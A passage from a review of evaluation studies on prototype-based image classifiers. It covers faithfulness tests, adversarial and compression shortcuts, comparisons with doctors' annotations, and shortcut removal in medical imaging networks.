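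In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues deleted the pixels that the display marks as important. If the display is right, the similarity score should fall sharply. They compared the usual enlarged similarity map with two other ways of tracing a score back to the pixels.

SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. Relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the score, dividing it at each layer among the values that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The version for prototypes, PRP, adds a rule for the layer that compares cells with prototypes. Unlike the enlarged map, PRP follows the network's connections and can assign relevance anywhere in the receptive field.

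The researchers blacked out up to 2% of the pixels, in steps of 0.1%, starting with the ones each method ranked highest. The table shows the average share of the original score that remained on test images, so a lower number means a more faithful map. All four rows use ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
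| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was barely better than choosing pixels at random. The methods differed least on the cropped birds, probably because a map is less likely to miss a bird that fills the picture. PRP did best in all four rows, but the results varied widely from image to image. SmoothGrads was slightly ahead when ProtoPNet used VGG-19.

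In a longer version of the test, Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the pixels in the training images that had supplied the prototypes. With ProtoPNet on ResNet-50, the average score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels (about 1,000 in a 224 by 224 image) were deleted. The same drop took around 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet on VGG-19. A match can therefore depend mostly on a small area even when the receptive field covers the whole image, and the enlarged map may put that area in the wrong place.

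The misplacement can make a sound network look biased. The bird dataset includes an outline of each bird, so the researchers could count background patches, which they defined as displayed patches with less than 5% of their area on the bird. These made up 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches on test images with the enlarged map, but only 0.5% with PRP. A user of the original display would have concluded that the network often identifies birds by branches and sky. Xu-Darme and colleagues warn that a poor display can also hide a real bias.

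Other researchers have since adopted PRP. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses it to draw the prototypes of the three networks it compares, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. PRP locates prototypes more accurately, but it does not show whether the network matched a colour, a texture or an outline. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that closeness in the embedding is not enough to make a network interpretable.

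### Birds: matches that people would not make

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tests whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. The first experiment searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's match from a sensible place, such as a bird's head, to an absurd one, such as the stomach. The noise could change each brightness value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

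Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the five scored higher at the new place than at the old one. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 as the underlying network and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. In the examples they show, the network still named the right species even though the explanation had changed.

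Training the network on images with similar noise lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, losses that would be far too large for clinical use.

The second experiment is closer to what can happen in practice, since a scanner is unlikely to produce such carefully chosen noise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, left the photographs of the other 100 unchanged, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. To people, the compressed and original photographs look almost the same.

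| Underlying network | Accuracy with the same species compressed | Accuracy with no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The network had learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species. If accuracy on the 100 untouched species stayed near 80%, the network correctly classified only about 10–20% of the photographs of the other species once the traces were gone. The display did not reveal this. It showed a bird part beside a similar-looking one, with a high score that dropped when the researchers fed in the uncompressed photograph. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the two versions of a photograph would have had different explanations.

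Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, largely fixed the accuracy problem. The networks then reached 76.3% to 77.7% accuracy on uncompressed photographs. The scores also became more stable, though not completely.

### Birds: prototypes made from cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the images. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with the others. After training it to identify the 200 bird species, they replaced each prototype with the most similar vector they could find in photographs of cars, then readjusted the final weights.

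With car prototypes, the best version identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6% for a second version and from 84.5% to 77.8% for the smallest. In one explanation, the main reason for calling a bird a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. In others, blue feathers matched blue paintwork.

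High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the displayed prototypes are meaningful. The prediction depends on the vectors, and the picture beside each vector only illustrates it. Baniecki and Biecek chose car vectors close to the originals, so the network could work much as before even though the pictures changed completely. Closeness mattered, because a simpler method that assigned car images to bird species at random lowered the best version's accuracy to 74.5%. Readjusting the final weights also helped, so part of the 85.7% accuracy may come from the flexibility of the last layer rather than from the prototypes.

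Some of the matches may still reflect what the network responded to. An eye and a headlight are both round and shiny, and a match between blue feathers and blue paint could mean that the network relies on colour. Baniecki and Biecek worry that people look for a resemblance and tend to find one. A doctor could easily accept a patch from the wrong disease, because the mismatch is less obvious than one between a bird and a car.

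### Chest X-rays: removing pixels from the prototype's own image

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) ran the closest medical counterpart to these tests in *Keep the Faith*. They trained ProtoPNet to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs on a public chest X-ray dataset, and also ran the test on images of birds and dogs. They replaced ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity score with squared distances, so that each prototype's contribution is directly proportional to its distance.

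The test uses the training image that supplied each prototype, where the distance is zero by definition. Removing pixels that matter should increase the distance. Wolf and colleagues compared ProtoPNet's enlarged map with a map of Shapley values, which come from game theory and here divide the distance among the pixels. A pixel's share is the average change in the distance when it joins a group of other pixels, taken over all possible groups. There are too many groups to check, so the software estimates the average.

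| Images | Enlarged map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |

The score adds up the changes in distance as pixels are removed, and a more negative score means that the match got worse. Removing the pixels that ProtoPNet's enlarged map ranked highest hardly affected the match on any of the three collections. Shapley values have a large lead partly because they are themselves defined by adding and removing pixels, but that doesn't explain why the enlarged map scored near zero.

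On the X-rays, nearly all of ProtoPNet's maps marked the background of the image. The Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine, and looked similar for most prototypes. A faithful map of a diffuse match may be too vague to help a doctor, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their Shapley maps are harder to interpret.

The networks were also weak. The one in the table had a balanced accuracy of 72.6%, with a spread of about 11 points, and another reached 79.8% even though its prototypes for each class had become nearly identical. A more accurate network might produce more distinct prototypes, so the experiment is better evidence about the display than about what a good pneumonia classifier learns.

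### Skin and bone images: a network that never abstained

PIP-Net's designers intended it to abstain on unfamiliar images. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to separate malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays. Accuracy was 86% to 88% on skin and 81% to 83% on bone, depending on the underlying network. They then gave the trained models photographs of birds.

On average, the networks accepted about 65% of the bird photographs as familiar, even when the researchers chose thresholds more favourable to PIP-Net than the one its designers proposed. The networks never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek report that they could not reproduce the designers' results on detecting unfamiliar images.

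The design may explain part of this, although the cause was not tested. The prototypes' shares add up to 1 at every cell, so a patch of feathers must be assigned to some prototype, and if that prototype has a positive weight, a class receives points. A bird photograph should also be easier to tell apart from the training images than an X-ray of the wrong joint, which a hospital is more likely to feed in by mistake, or an image of a disease that the network has never seen. A doctor should not treat an answer from PIP-Net as a sign that the image is of a kind the network was trained on.

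Baniecki and Biecek also studied deliberate tampering with medical PIP-Nets, and found that the displayed prototypes can hide the cause of a changed prediction.

### Other tests on medical prototype networks

Few other medical studies test faithfulness. Le and colleagues recommend removing the matched region and measuring the effect. Djoumessi and colleagues did this with Proto-BagNet, but that network has a small receptive field, so their result does not establish faithfulness in networks with a wide one.

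Khanbayov and colleagues' finding that GRAPE ignores its graph concerns a later step, between the scores and the label. If displayed, that graph would have looked medically sensible, but it would not have explained the prediction.

### How far the bird results carry over

Wolf and colleagues found that enlarged maps can mark the wrong pixels on both bird images and chest X-rays. The boxes are drawn the same way for both, so the problem probably affects any medical network that uses this method. Elhadri and colleagues report that in medical applications the displayed prototypes often do not align with the image, and that many are irrelevant to the task.

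The effects may differ in size on medical images. The bird networks choose among 200 species, while many medical networks choose between two labels. A bird stands out from its background, but nearly everything in a mammogram is breast tissue, so a misplaced box would usually land on other anatomy and be harder to spot. The matches by colour could recur in skin photographs but not in X-rays. JPEG compression did so much damage because Hoffmann and colleagues tied it perfectly to half of the species. In a hospital archive, the damage would depend on how closely the compression, or some other trace of the equipment, correlates with the diagnosis.

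Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound images could disturb prototype matches as JPEG compression did, but they tested only bird images. They consider the problem more serious in medicine because a mistaken match between two patches of tissue is much harder to spot than one between a bird's head and stomach.

### What the designers of prototype networks reply

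Some of the criticism comes from people who designed prototype networks. Four of ProtoPool's designers worked on the test by Sacha and colleagues, in which ProtoPool gained least from the remedy. Elhadri and colleagues, who include designers of PIP-Net and ProtoPool, concede that a similarity score has no clear meaning for a person, that the field lacks standard tests, and that prototype networks have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanations.

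They still regard the basic design as interpretable because a simple final layer computes the label from the prototypes alone. They point to newer designs that try to clarify what a match means. One shows several training patches for each prototype, which makes the common pattern easier to see but leaves the user to name it. Another, LucidPPN, shows how much a match depends on colour but does not separate shape from texture.

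Baniecki and Biecek argue that prototype networks should not be called interpretable. They consider prototypes useful for visualising a network after training, but see no reason to trust these networks more than ordinary ones in medicine. They prefer concept bottleneck models, which first predict named findings learned from labelled examples and then compute the diagnosis from those findings. They did not include concept bottleneck models in their experiments.

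The two sides mostly disagree about how useful the simple final layer is. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it lets a doctor check how the scores produced the label. But if the patch shown beside a score is misplaced, the doctor can check the arithmetic without knowing what the score means.

### What altered images can show

Experiments of this kind can show cause and effect inside the network. If a score falls when only the pixels outside the box change, the score depended on those pixels, even though the display highlights only the box. Measuring how much the box overlaps a doctor's markings cannot show which pixels the score depended on.

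A prototype score that stays stable when the image is altered does not establish that the displayed match drives the prediction. The score might still change under other alterations, and a change in one prototype's score need not change the label. None of the experiments added a second lesion, widened a heart or made one breast differ from the other. They tested the link between a patch and its score, but not whether a whole-image decision depended on number, size or symmetry.

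Altered images may also be unlike anything the network was trained on. Real X-rays do not have black holes in them, so a score may fall because the holes have sharp edges, not because the missing tissue mattered. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited their main test to 2% of the image for this reason. Their comparison with random pixels gives some idea of how much the holes alone affect the score, but it is imperfect because random pixels are scattered and the pixels a map selects tend to lie together, so the two leave holes of different shapes.

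Sacha and colleagues covered parts of the training images, which makes covered areas familiar to the network but also changes the network being tested. For a classifier already in use, researchers could fill the same area with black, grey or plausible healthy tissue and compare the results. If the score falls by a similar amount each time, the missing tissue is a more likely cause than the fill.

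## Checking prototypes against doctors' annotations

Few medical studies alter images to test a prototype network. More often, developers compare the displayed patches with areas that doctors have marked. The comparison can show whether prototypes match diseased tissue and whether each one stands for a single kind of finding, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness to how the network makes its decision.

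### Accuracy on three mammogram collections

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net on mammograms and compared them with three ordinary networks, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and GMIC. All three prototype networks used ConvNeXt for their convolutional layers. GMIC finds suspicious regions on its own and combines them with the whole image.

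Two of the collections, CBIS-DDSM (3,103 mammograms) and CMMD (5,202 mammograms from China), use the labels benign and malignant. VinDr-Mammo (20,000 mammograms from Vietnam) uses the five grades of suspicion that radiologists assign. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | CBIS-DDSM | VinDr-Mammo | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
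| ConvNeXt | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GMIC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| PIP-Net | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

On the first two collections, the prototype networks scored 0.01 to 0.05 below ConvNeXt. BRAIxProtoPNet++ had the highest score on CMMD, but its runs varied by about 0.02, and ConvNeXt had a slightly higher F1 score (0.74 against 0.72). In its original design, BRAIxProtoPNet++ also takes half of its final score from an ordinary whole-image branch, so its lead is weak evidence for prototypes.

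### What the measures count

Pathak and colleagues could evaluate the prototypes only on CBIS-DDSM, the only collection with detailed annotations. Radiologists had marked a region of interest around each abnormality in its images and described it as a mass, with a shape and margin, or as calcification, with a form and distribution.

For each prototype, the researchers took the ten training images with the highest scores and placed a square of 130 by 130 pixels at the match. The images measured 1,536 by 768 pixels, so a square covers 1.4% of the image. They then computed several measures, including these:

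- Relevance is the share of prototypes whose square contains the centre of a region of interest in at least one of the ten images.
- Purity is the share of a relevant prototype's ten squares that contain an abnormality of its most common category. With four masses, one calcification and five squares of normal tissue, purity is 0.4.
- Coverage is the share of 132 detailed categories, such as an oval mass with a sharp margin, that at least one relevant prototype represents.
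- Class agreement is the share of relevant prototypes that have their largest weight for the class, benign or malignant, to which their category usually belongs.
- Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area that a square and the region of interest share on a test image, divided by the total area they cover.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
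| Purity, mass or calcification | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Coverage | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Class agreement | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Overlap, top prototype | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Overlap, top ten prototypes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Prototypes in the network | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Prototypes contributing per image | 398 | 400 | 27 |

### Reading the mammogram results

Between 28% and 36% of the prototypes touched the centre of a marked abnormality in at least one of their ten best images. This is a lenient standard. Ten squares placed at random would contain a given point at least once in about 13% of cases, or 25% if they fell only on the breast and the breast filled half the image. Pathak and colleagues do not report a chance level, so it is unclear how far their results exceed it. ProtoPNet's figure also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

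The measure can also be too strict. A prototype of a spiky margin might match the edge of a large mass without reaching its centre, and would then count as irrelevant.

Purity was low partly because many squares contained no abnormality. There are only two broad types of abnormality, so purity would be at least 0.5 if all ten squares contained one. The relevant prototypes in BRAIxProtoPNet++ had a purity of 0.22, so more than half of their squares must have contained none. Some prototypes also mixed findings. One in PIP-Net matched mostly irregular, spiky masses but also calcifications, so a doctor could not give it a single name.

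BRAIxProtoPNet++ covered the most categories, but its prototypes often repeated them. In one run, its 135 relevant prototypes represented only 33 categories. ProtoPNet's class agreement of 0.52 is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so even its relevant prototypes often counted towards the wrong diagnosis.

An overlap of 0.07 is very low, equivalent to two boxes of the same size sharing about 13% of their area. But the fixed square makes high scores hard to achieve, since a square entirely inside a region four times its size scores only 0.25. If every hit scored 0.25, an average of 0.04 would mean the top prototype hit the region in about one image in six. GMIC, the ordinary network, scored 0.05 with its six suspicious regions, so it was no better at finding the marked areas.

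On a typical mammogram, 314 of ProtoPNet's prototypes raised the score for the correct class and 84 lowered it. A display of the top three therefore shows less than 1% of the contributions. The rest included duplicates and patches of chest muscle, black background and image edges. PIP-Net used 27 prototypes per image on average, but this number varied widely between runs.

Pathak and colleagues caution that the standard ways of displaying a match are imprecise and that pixels outside the patch can influence the match. Low overlap with doctors' annotations could therefore come from poor prototypes, a poor display or both. Wolf and colleagues' chest X-ray tests give good reason to suspect the display.

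### Results with doctors' marks in training

IAIA-BL, the breast-mass network trained with a radiologist's marks, matched the marked areas much more closely. Barnett and colleagues measured activation precision, the share of the top 5% of pixels in a prototype's enlarged similarity map that lie inside the marked area. They rejected intersection over union because a prototype may match only a short stretch of the margin, and leaving out the rest should not lower its score.

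| Network and map | Inside the area of the mass | On the marked parts of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Using the doctors' annotations did not reduce accuracy. For the type of margin, the area under the curve was 0.951 for IAIA-BL, 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for VGG-16, an ordinary network. For malignancy, it was 0.84 for IAIA-BL and 0.87 for VGG-16. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same 75 masses reached 0.91, but they had more information than the networks.

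Activation precision improved greatly, from 0.51 to 0.94, but training had optimized almost the same quantity. The penalty lowers values of the enlarged map outside the marked area, and activation precision is computed from that map. A network with a wide receptive field could satisfy the penalty by placing its high scores over the mass while the vectors there still reflected tissue elsewhere, and its activation precision would still be high.

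The marks also came from one radiologist. Earlier studies of how well radiologists agree on mass margins found kappa values between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. IAIA-BL's kappa with its annotator was 0.74. Barnett and colleagues present this as better than typical agreement between radiologists, but a network trained on one person's labels may have learned that person's habits. A second radiologist might have marked different stretches of the margin, which would change the 0.41 figure.

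### Polyps and a radiologist's ratings

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology, evaluated prototype networks on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps, which are growths in the lining of the bowel. It reports an average overlap score of 0.25 between the prototypes and boxes drawn by physicians. Two boxes of equal size get that score when each covers 40% of the other.

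The standard deviation was 0.29, larger than the average. Overlap cannot fall below zero, so the prototypes must have matched the boxes well on some images and hardly at all on others. A doctor looking at one display would not know whether the match was good or poor. The researchers also linked the prototypes to written descriptions of polyps, and say this still needs improvement.

An annotated box can show that a patch lies on a mass, but not whether the patch resembles the training patch shown beside it in a way that matters medically. In a preliminary evaluation for *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, one radiologist judged 30 pairs of patches from a ProtoPNet trained on breast masses and found 20 clinically similar. When the network predicted "benign", the radiologist found the explanation sufficiently satisfying in only half of the cases.

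### Bird photographs with marked parts

Photographs of birds allow a stricter test, because the standard collection also records where each bird's parts are. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using birds, cars and two collections of animal photographs. For the comparison with bird parts, they located each match with relevance propagation (PRP), so the usual enlarged map cannot explain the results.

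They checked which parts each prototype covered across all the test images. Consistency was low for all three networks. A prototype that seemed to represent a wing in one photograph usually covered different parts in other photographs. PIP-Net was slightly more consistent than the other two, but notably less consistent than its designers had found by looking only at each prototype's ten closest training images. Pathak and colleagues' purity scores also come from the ten best training images, so they may be higher than they would be across all new mammograms.

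ProtoPNet's own method for automatically removing background prototypes deleted only about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and the share of the displayed area that was background hardly changed.

Schlinge and colleagues counted a prototype as active when its score was at least a tenth of the highest score in the image. By this standard, ProtoPNet had about 1,350 active prototypes per bird photograph, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. But the number depends heavily on the design. On ten classes of animals, ProtoPNet, with only 50 prototypes in total, had about 16 active, and PIP-Net had 71.

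Their networks were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on birds and cars than the originals, partly because they used the same settings for all three. Better-trained networks might have more consistent prototypes.

### Synthetic nodules with known attributes

Annotations of real scans are incomplete, and experts disagree about them. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using generated images. Software draws abstract grey shapes resembling lung nodules, with chosen values for roundness, spiculation, edge sharpness, size and brightness, each graded from 1 to 5. A sixth attribute is whether the nodule has an internal structure. A fixed rule assigns each shape a class from 1 to 5 based on these attributes, so the researchers know both the correct label and the reason for it.

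Researchers tested two networks they had designed, Proto-Caps and HierViT, which display one training image per attribute. They counted a displayed prototype as correct if its grade was within one point of the true grade, except for internal structure, where the grades had to match exactly.

| Attribute | HierViT | Proto-Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Spiculation | 0.998 | 0.915 |
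| Edge sharpness | 0.880 | 0.945 |
| Size | 0.960 | 0.863 |
| Brightness | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Internal structure | 0.964 | 0.979 |

The tolerance of one grade inflates these scores. If the grades were evenly spread, a network that always displayed a prototype of grade 3 would be correct 60% of the time. Both networks did far better. When the researchers computed the class from the displayed prototypes instead of the image, it was within one grade of the truth for 97.7% of images with HierViT and 98.8% with Proto-Caps.

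The known rule also let Gallée and colleagues test the reasoning behind the label. Under this rule, an oval shape raises the class of a nodule without internal structure and lowers the class of a nodule with it. When they varied roundness and kept the other attributes fixed, the tested networks, including two ordinary ones, followed the rule only for nodules without internal structure. A display could therefore have shown the right prototypes for roundness and internal structure even though the network had not learned how the two combine. With the full training set, all five networks put at least 95% of test images within one grade of the correct class, so the error was not visible in their accuracy either.

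HierViT's heatmaps for individual attributes were vague and followed the general outline of the nodule instead of the parts that define each attribute, such as the spikes for spiculation. This comparison was only visual, but it shows that a network can grade an attribute correctly while its map marks the wrong area.

Gallée and colleagues also propose a Trust Index, defined as class accuracy minus the ratio of attribute accuracy to class accuracy. They interpret a negative value as a sign that the network has learned the attributes but not how to combine them. However, a network with an accuracy of 0.8 on both gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, even though it predicts attributes and class equally well. The index therefore reflects ordinary inaccuracy as well as any imbalance between the two accuracies.

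The synthetic nodules are not medically valid, and Gallée and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to real scans. The images can still reveal errors in a network's reasoning, because a network that fails on a simple known rule cannot be assumed to handle a more complicated clinical one.

### Why the right place can mislead

A doctor's box marks where the disease is, and the display marks where the software places the match. Neither shows which pixels the network relied on, so each result of the comparison has at least two possible explanations.

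| | Network relied on the marked tissue | Network relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Display inside the box | The display is right | The display looks right but misleads |
| Display outside the box | The software misplaced the match | The display may be a true report of a bad model |

Suppose a hospital puts a text marker on the films of patients with suspected cancer, and a network learns to use it. If the receptive field is wide, a cell over the mass can respond to the marker in the corner. The display then shows the mass beside a similar mass from a training image, and the overlap with the doctor's box around the mass is high. A second network might display the marker itself. Its overlap would be zero, but its explanation would be more faithful, and also more useful because a doctor could see that something was wrong.

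Choosing networks by overlap score would favour the first of these two. Training with doctors' annotations may reduce a network's reliance on the marker, or may only move the display onto the mass.

A low score is just as ambiguous, because the model may have used information from outside the mass or the map may be misplaced. Barnett and colleagues drew the first conclusion about ProtoPNet and VGG-16 from the maps, and they may be right. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' bird experiments, changing only the display method made nearly all of ProtoTree's background patches disappear. Le and colleagues accordingly treat faithfulness and clinical meaning as separate properties, each with its own test.

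### Signs that a box cannot mark

Doctors' boxes suit findings that lie in one place. A box around an enlarged heart leaves out the width of the chest, and a box around dense tissue in one breast leaves out the other breast. A prototype could therefore cover the heart perfectly even if the network never compared the heart's width with the chest's.

Even if doctors mark every haemorrhage in a retina, the top prototype's overlap with their annotations may be high when it finds only one. *PiPViT* (2025) describes a more suitable measure for drusen, the small deposits under the retina. It treats a prototype as a detector and counts both the marked drusen it misses and the healthy areas it highlights as errors. This tests whether the prototype's map marks all the lesions, but not whether their number affected the label.

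In CBIS-DDSM, radiologists recorded how calcifications were distributed, for example along one segment of the breast. Purity for this description was between 0.24 and 0.27, among the lowest of all the categories, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A square covering 1.4% of the image may be too small to show such a pattern.

Evidence can also come from tissue that no doctor would mark as diseased. Barnett and colleagues point out that a network could infer a patient's age, which helps to predict cancer, from the density of normal breast tissue. They regard this as confounding information, but a doctor might accept it in a model that estimates risk. Either way, a prototype of dense tissue would count as irrelevant in Pathak and colleagues' evaluation.

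A healthy mammogram has nothing for doctors to draw a box around, so relevance and overlap are undefined. These measures therefore cannot be used to check the patches that a network displays as its reasons for calling a mammogram normal, which is the most common result in screening.

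## Finding and removing shortcuts with prototypes

An experiment with a known shortcut can show what a network relied on, which a comparison with boxes drawn by doctors cannot. Researchers add the shortcut to an image, or remove the prototypes that respond to it, and check whether the predicted label changes. Nauta and colleagues did both with PIP-Net, where setting a prototype's weight in the scoring sheet to zero removes it without retraining.

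### Colour charts on skin photographs

In the skin collection, half of the photographs of benign lesions show oval coloured patches used as a colour chart for calibrating images, but none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A network that labels every image with a chart benign is therefore always right about those images.

Nauta and colleagues used existing outlines of the charts to find the prototypes that responded to charts. They counted a prototype as chart-related if at least 20% of the image patches where it appeared overlapped a chart, and 43 prototypes met this standard. They then pasted charts into photographs of malignant lesions and ran PIP-Net with and without the 43 prototypes. The table shows the share of images the network classified correctly.

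| Test images | All prototypes on | Chart prototypes off |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted chart | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a chart | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| All unaltered images | 94.1% | 93.5% |

The original network recognised 242 of the 361 malignant lesions without a chart. Pasting a chart into the same images reduced this to 33. Some of this drop could have come from the chart covering skin or adding sharp edges, but the network without the chart prototypes still recognised 237 lesions in the same altered images. Most of the drop therefore came through the 43 chart prototypes.

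Accuracy on the ordinary test set could not have revealed the shortcut, because that set contains no malignant lesion with a chart. The shortcut never led to a wrong answer there, and it helped with the benign images. Switching off the chart prototypes lowered overall accuracy from 94.1% to 93.5%. A developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the version that missed 91% of malignant lesions when a chart was in the image.

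Removing the shortcut had a small drawback. According to the table, the corrected network recognised 8 more of the unaltered malignant lesions but raised about 27 more false alarms on benign ones. Its explanations also became much shorter. For benign images with a chart, the average number of prototypes found fell from 13.6 to 2.6, so most of the prototypes on the original scoring sheet had been pieces of the chart.

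The corrected network still classified 99.9% of benign images with a chart correctly, but only 93.8% of those without. The charts themselves probably explain little of this gap, because pasting one into a malignant image now made little difference. The lesions in the chart images may be easier to classify. Those photographs could also share some other trace of where they were taken, such as the lighting, which pasting a chart would not transfer.

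The experiment is stronger evidence about correcting a shortcut than about discovering one, because researchers already knew about the charts and had their outlines. Nauta and colleagues note that a person could have picked out the chart prototypes by eye, since the network used only 119 prototypes. That seems plausible, as the charts are bright coloured ovals on skin.

### A view for patients who cannot move

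The hip X-rays contained an unexpected shortcut. Nauta and colleagues inspected the prototypes and found that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one view of the hip. The hospital takes this view only in the emergency room, for patients who cannot move, and most of these patients have something seriously wrong. Some of the images show the edge of the bed.

After the researchers switched off the 20 prototypes, PIP-Net gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view because it found no other evidence of a fracture in them. Abstaining in this way is safer than guessing, although PIP-Net did not abstain in Baniecki and Biecek's tests with bird photographs.

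Nauta and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. This is likely, but the evidence is weaker than for the skin photographs, because a fracture looks different from another angle and a network may need separate prototypes for each view. In the ankle X-rays, one PIP-Net prototype for "no fracture" appears only in front views and another covers the same joint in side views, which the researchers regard as sensible. If some of the 20 hip prototypes matched real fractures as they look in the emergency view, switching them off would also have produced zero scores. A stronger test would count how often the network predicts a fracture in emergency views of patients without one. Nauta and colleagues reported neither this test nor the accuracy of the corrected hip network.

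The hip result matters for whole-image decisions because the prototypes displayed only patches, while the view is a property of the entire image and the patient's immobility is not in the image. To find the shortcut from these patches, someone had to notice that 20 prototypes appeared in the same kind of image and know when the hospital takes that view. A doctor reading the explanation for one patient would have seen part of a hip beside a similar part of another hip, with no indication that the match depended on the view.

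Another hip prototype, which had one of the two highest weights for "fracture", always appeared where the thigh bone meets the socket, although the break is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in these patches may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age. The network may have been estimating age from the bone. Older patients break their hips more often, so a doctor could see an age estimate as useful evidence or as a shortcut.

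Other prototypes exposed faults in the data. One responded to plaster casts and splints on ankle X-rays, which showed that the collection included follow-up images it should have excluded. In a collection of bone X-rays from several body parts, a prototype for metal implants appeared in an image labelled "normal", although that collection counts implants as abnormal. PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it receives any labels, so some prototypes show such artefacts even when the artefacts don't affect the diagnosis.

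### Switching off or retraining

Switching off a prototype leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the effect is easy to predict, but the network cannot learn better evidence to replace that prototype. ProtoPDebug, introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022), retrains the network instead. It shows a person the training images that each prototype matches best. The person marks the matches that look like shortcuts, and further training penalises any prototype that responds to something similar. A second penalty keeps the network from forgetting prototypes that the person approved.

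ProtoPDebug was tested on photographs of five bird species, three of which had a coloured square added to every training image. With one marked example per square, it performed as well as a network trained on clean photographs. The training method from IAIA-BL, which penalises matches outside marked areas, performed worse even with marks on every training image. Each IAIA-BL mark only rules out an area of one image, while ProtoPDebug penalises matches to the square wherever it appears.

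Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another. On ordinary bird photographs, a prototype that matched tree branches switched to matching a chain after the first correction, and the person had to reject that too. The process stops when the person no longer sees a bad prototype, but shortcuts may remain.

Bontempelli and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and tested it on images from other collections. Correcting the network raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. About a third of the test images were positive, so if the score refers to the COVID-19 class, calling every image positive would have scored 0.51.

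*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses prototypical patches to find shortcuts in an ordinary vision transformer. The software groups images by embedding, picks out the patches that distinguish the groups, and has a language model describe them. A person or an automatic rule then decides which group contains a shortcut. The software deletes patches that resemble the shortcut from each new image before the network classifies it. The medical tests used coloured patches on skin photographs and markers on knee X-rays. Deleting patches works for these because the rest of the image remains, but if a shortcut were in every patch, nothing would be left to classify.

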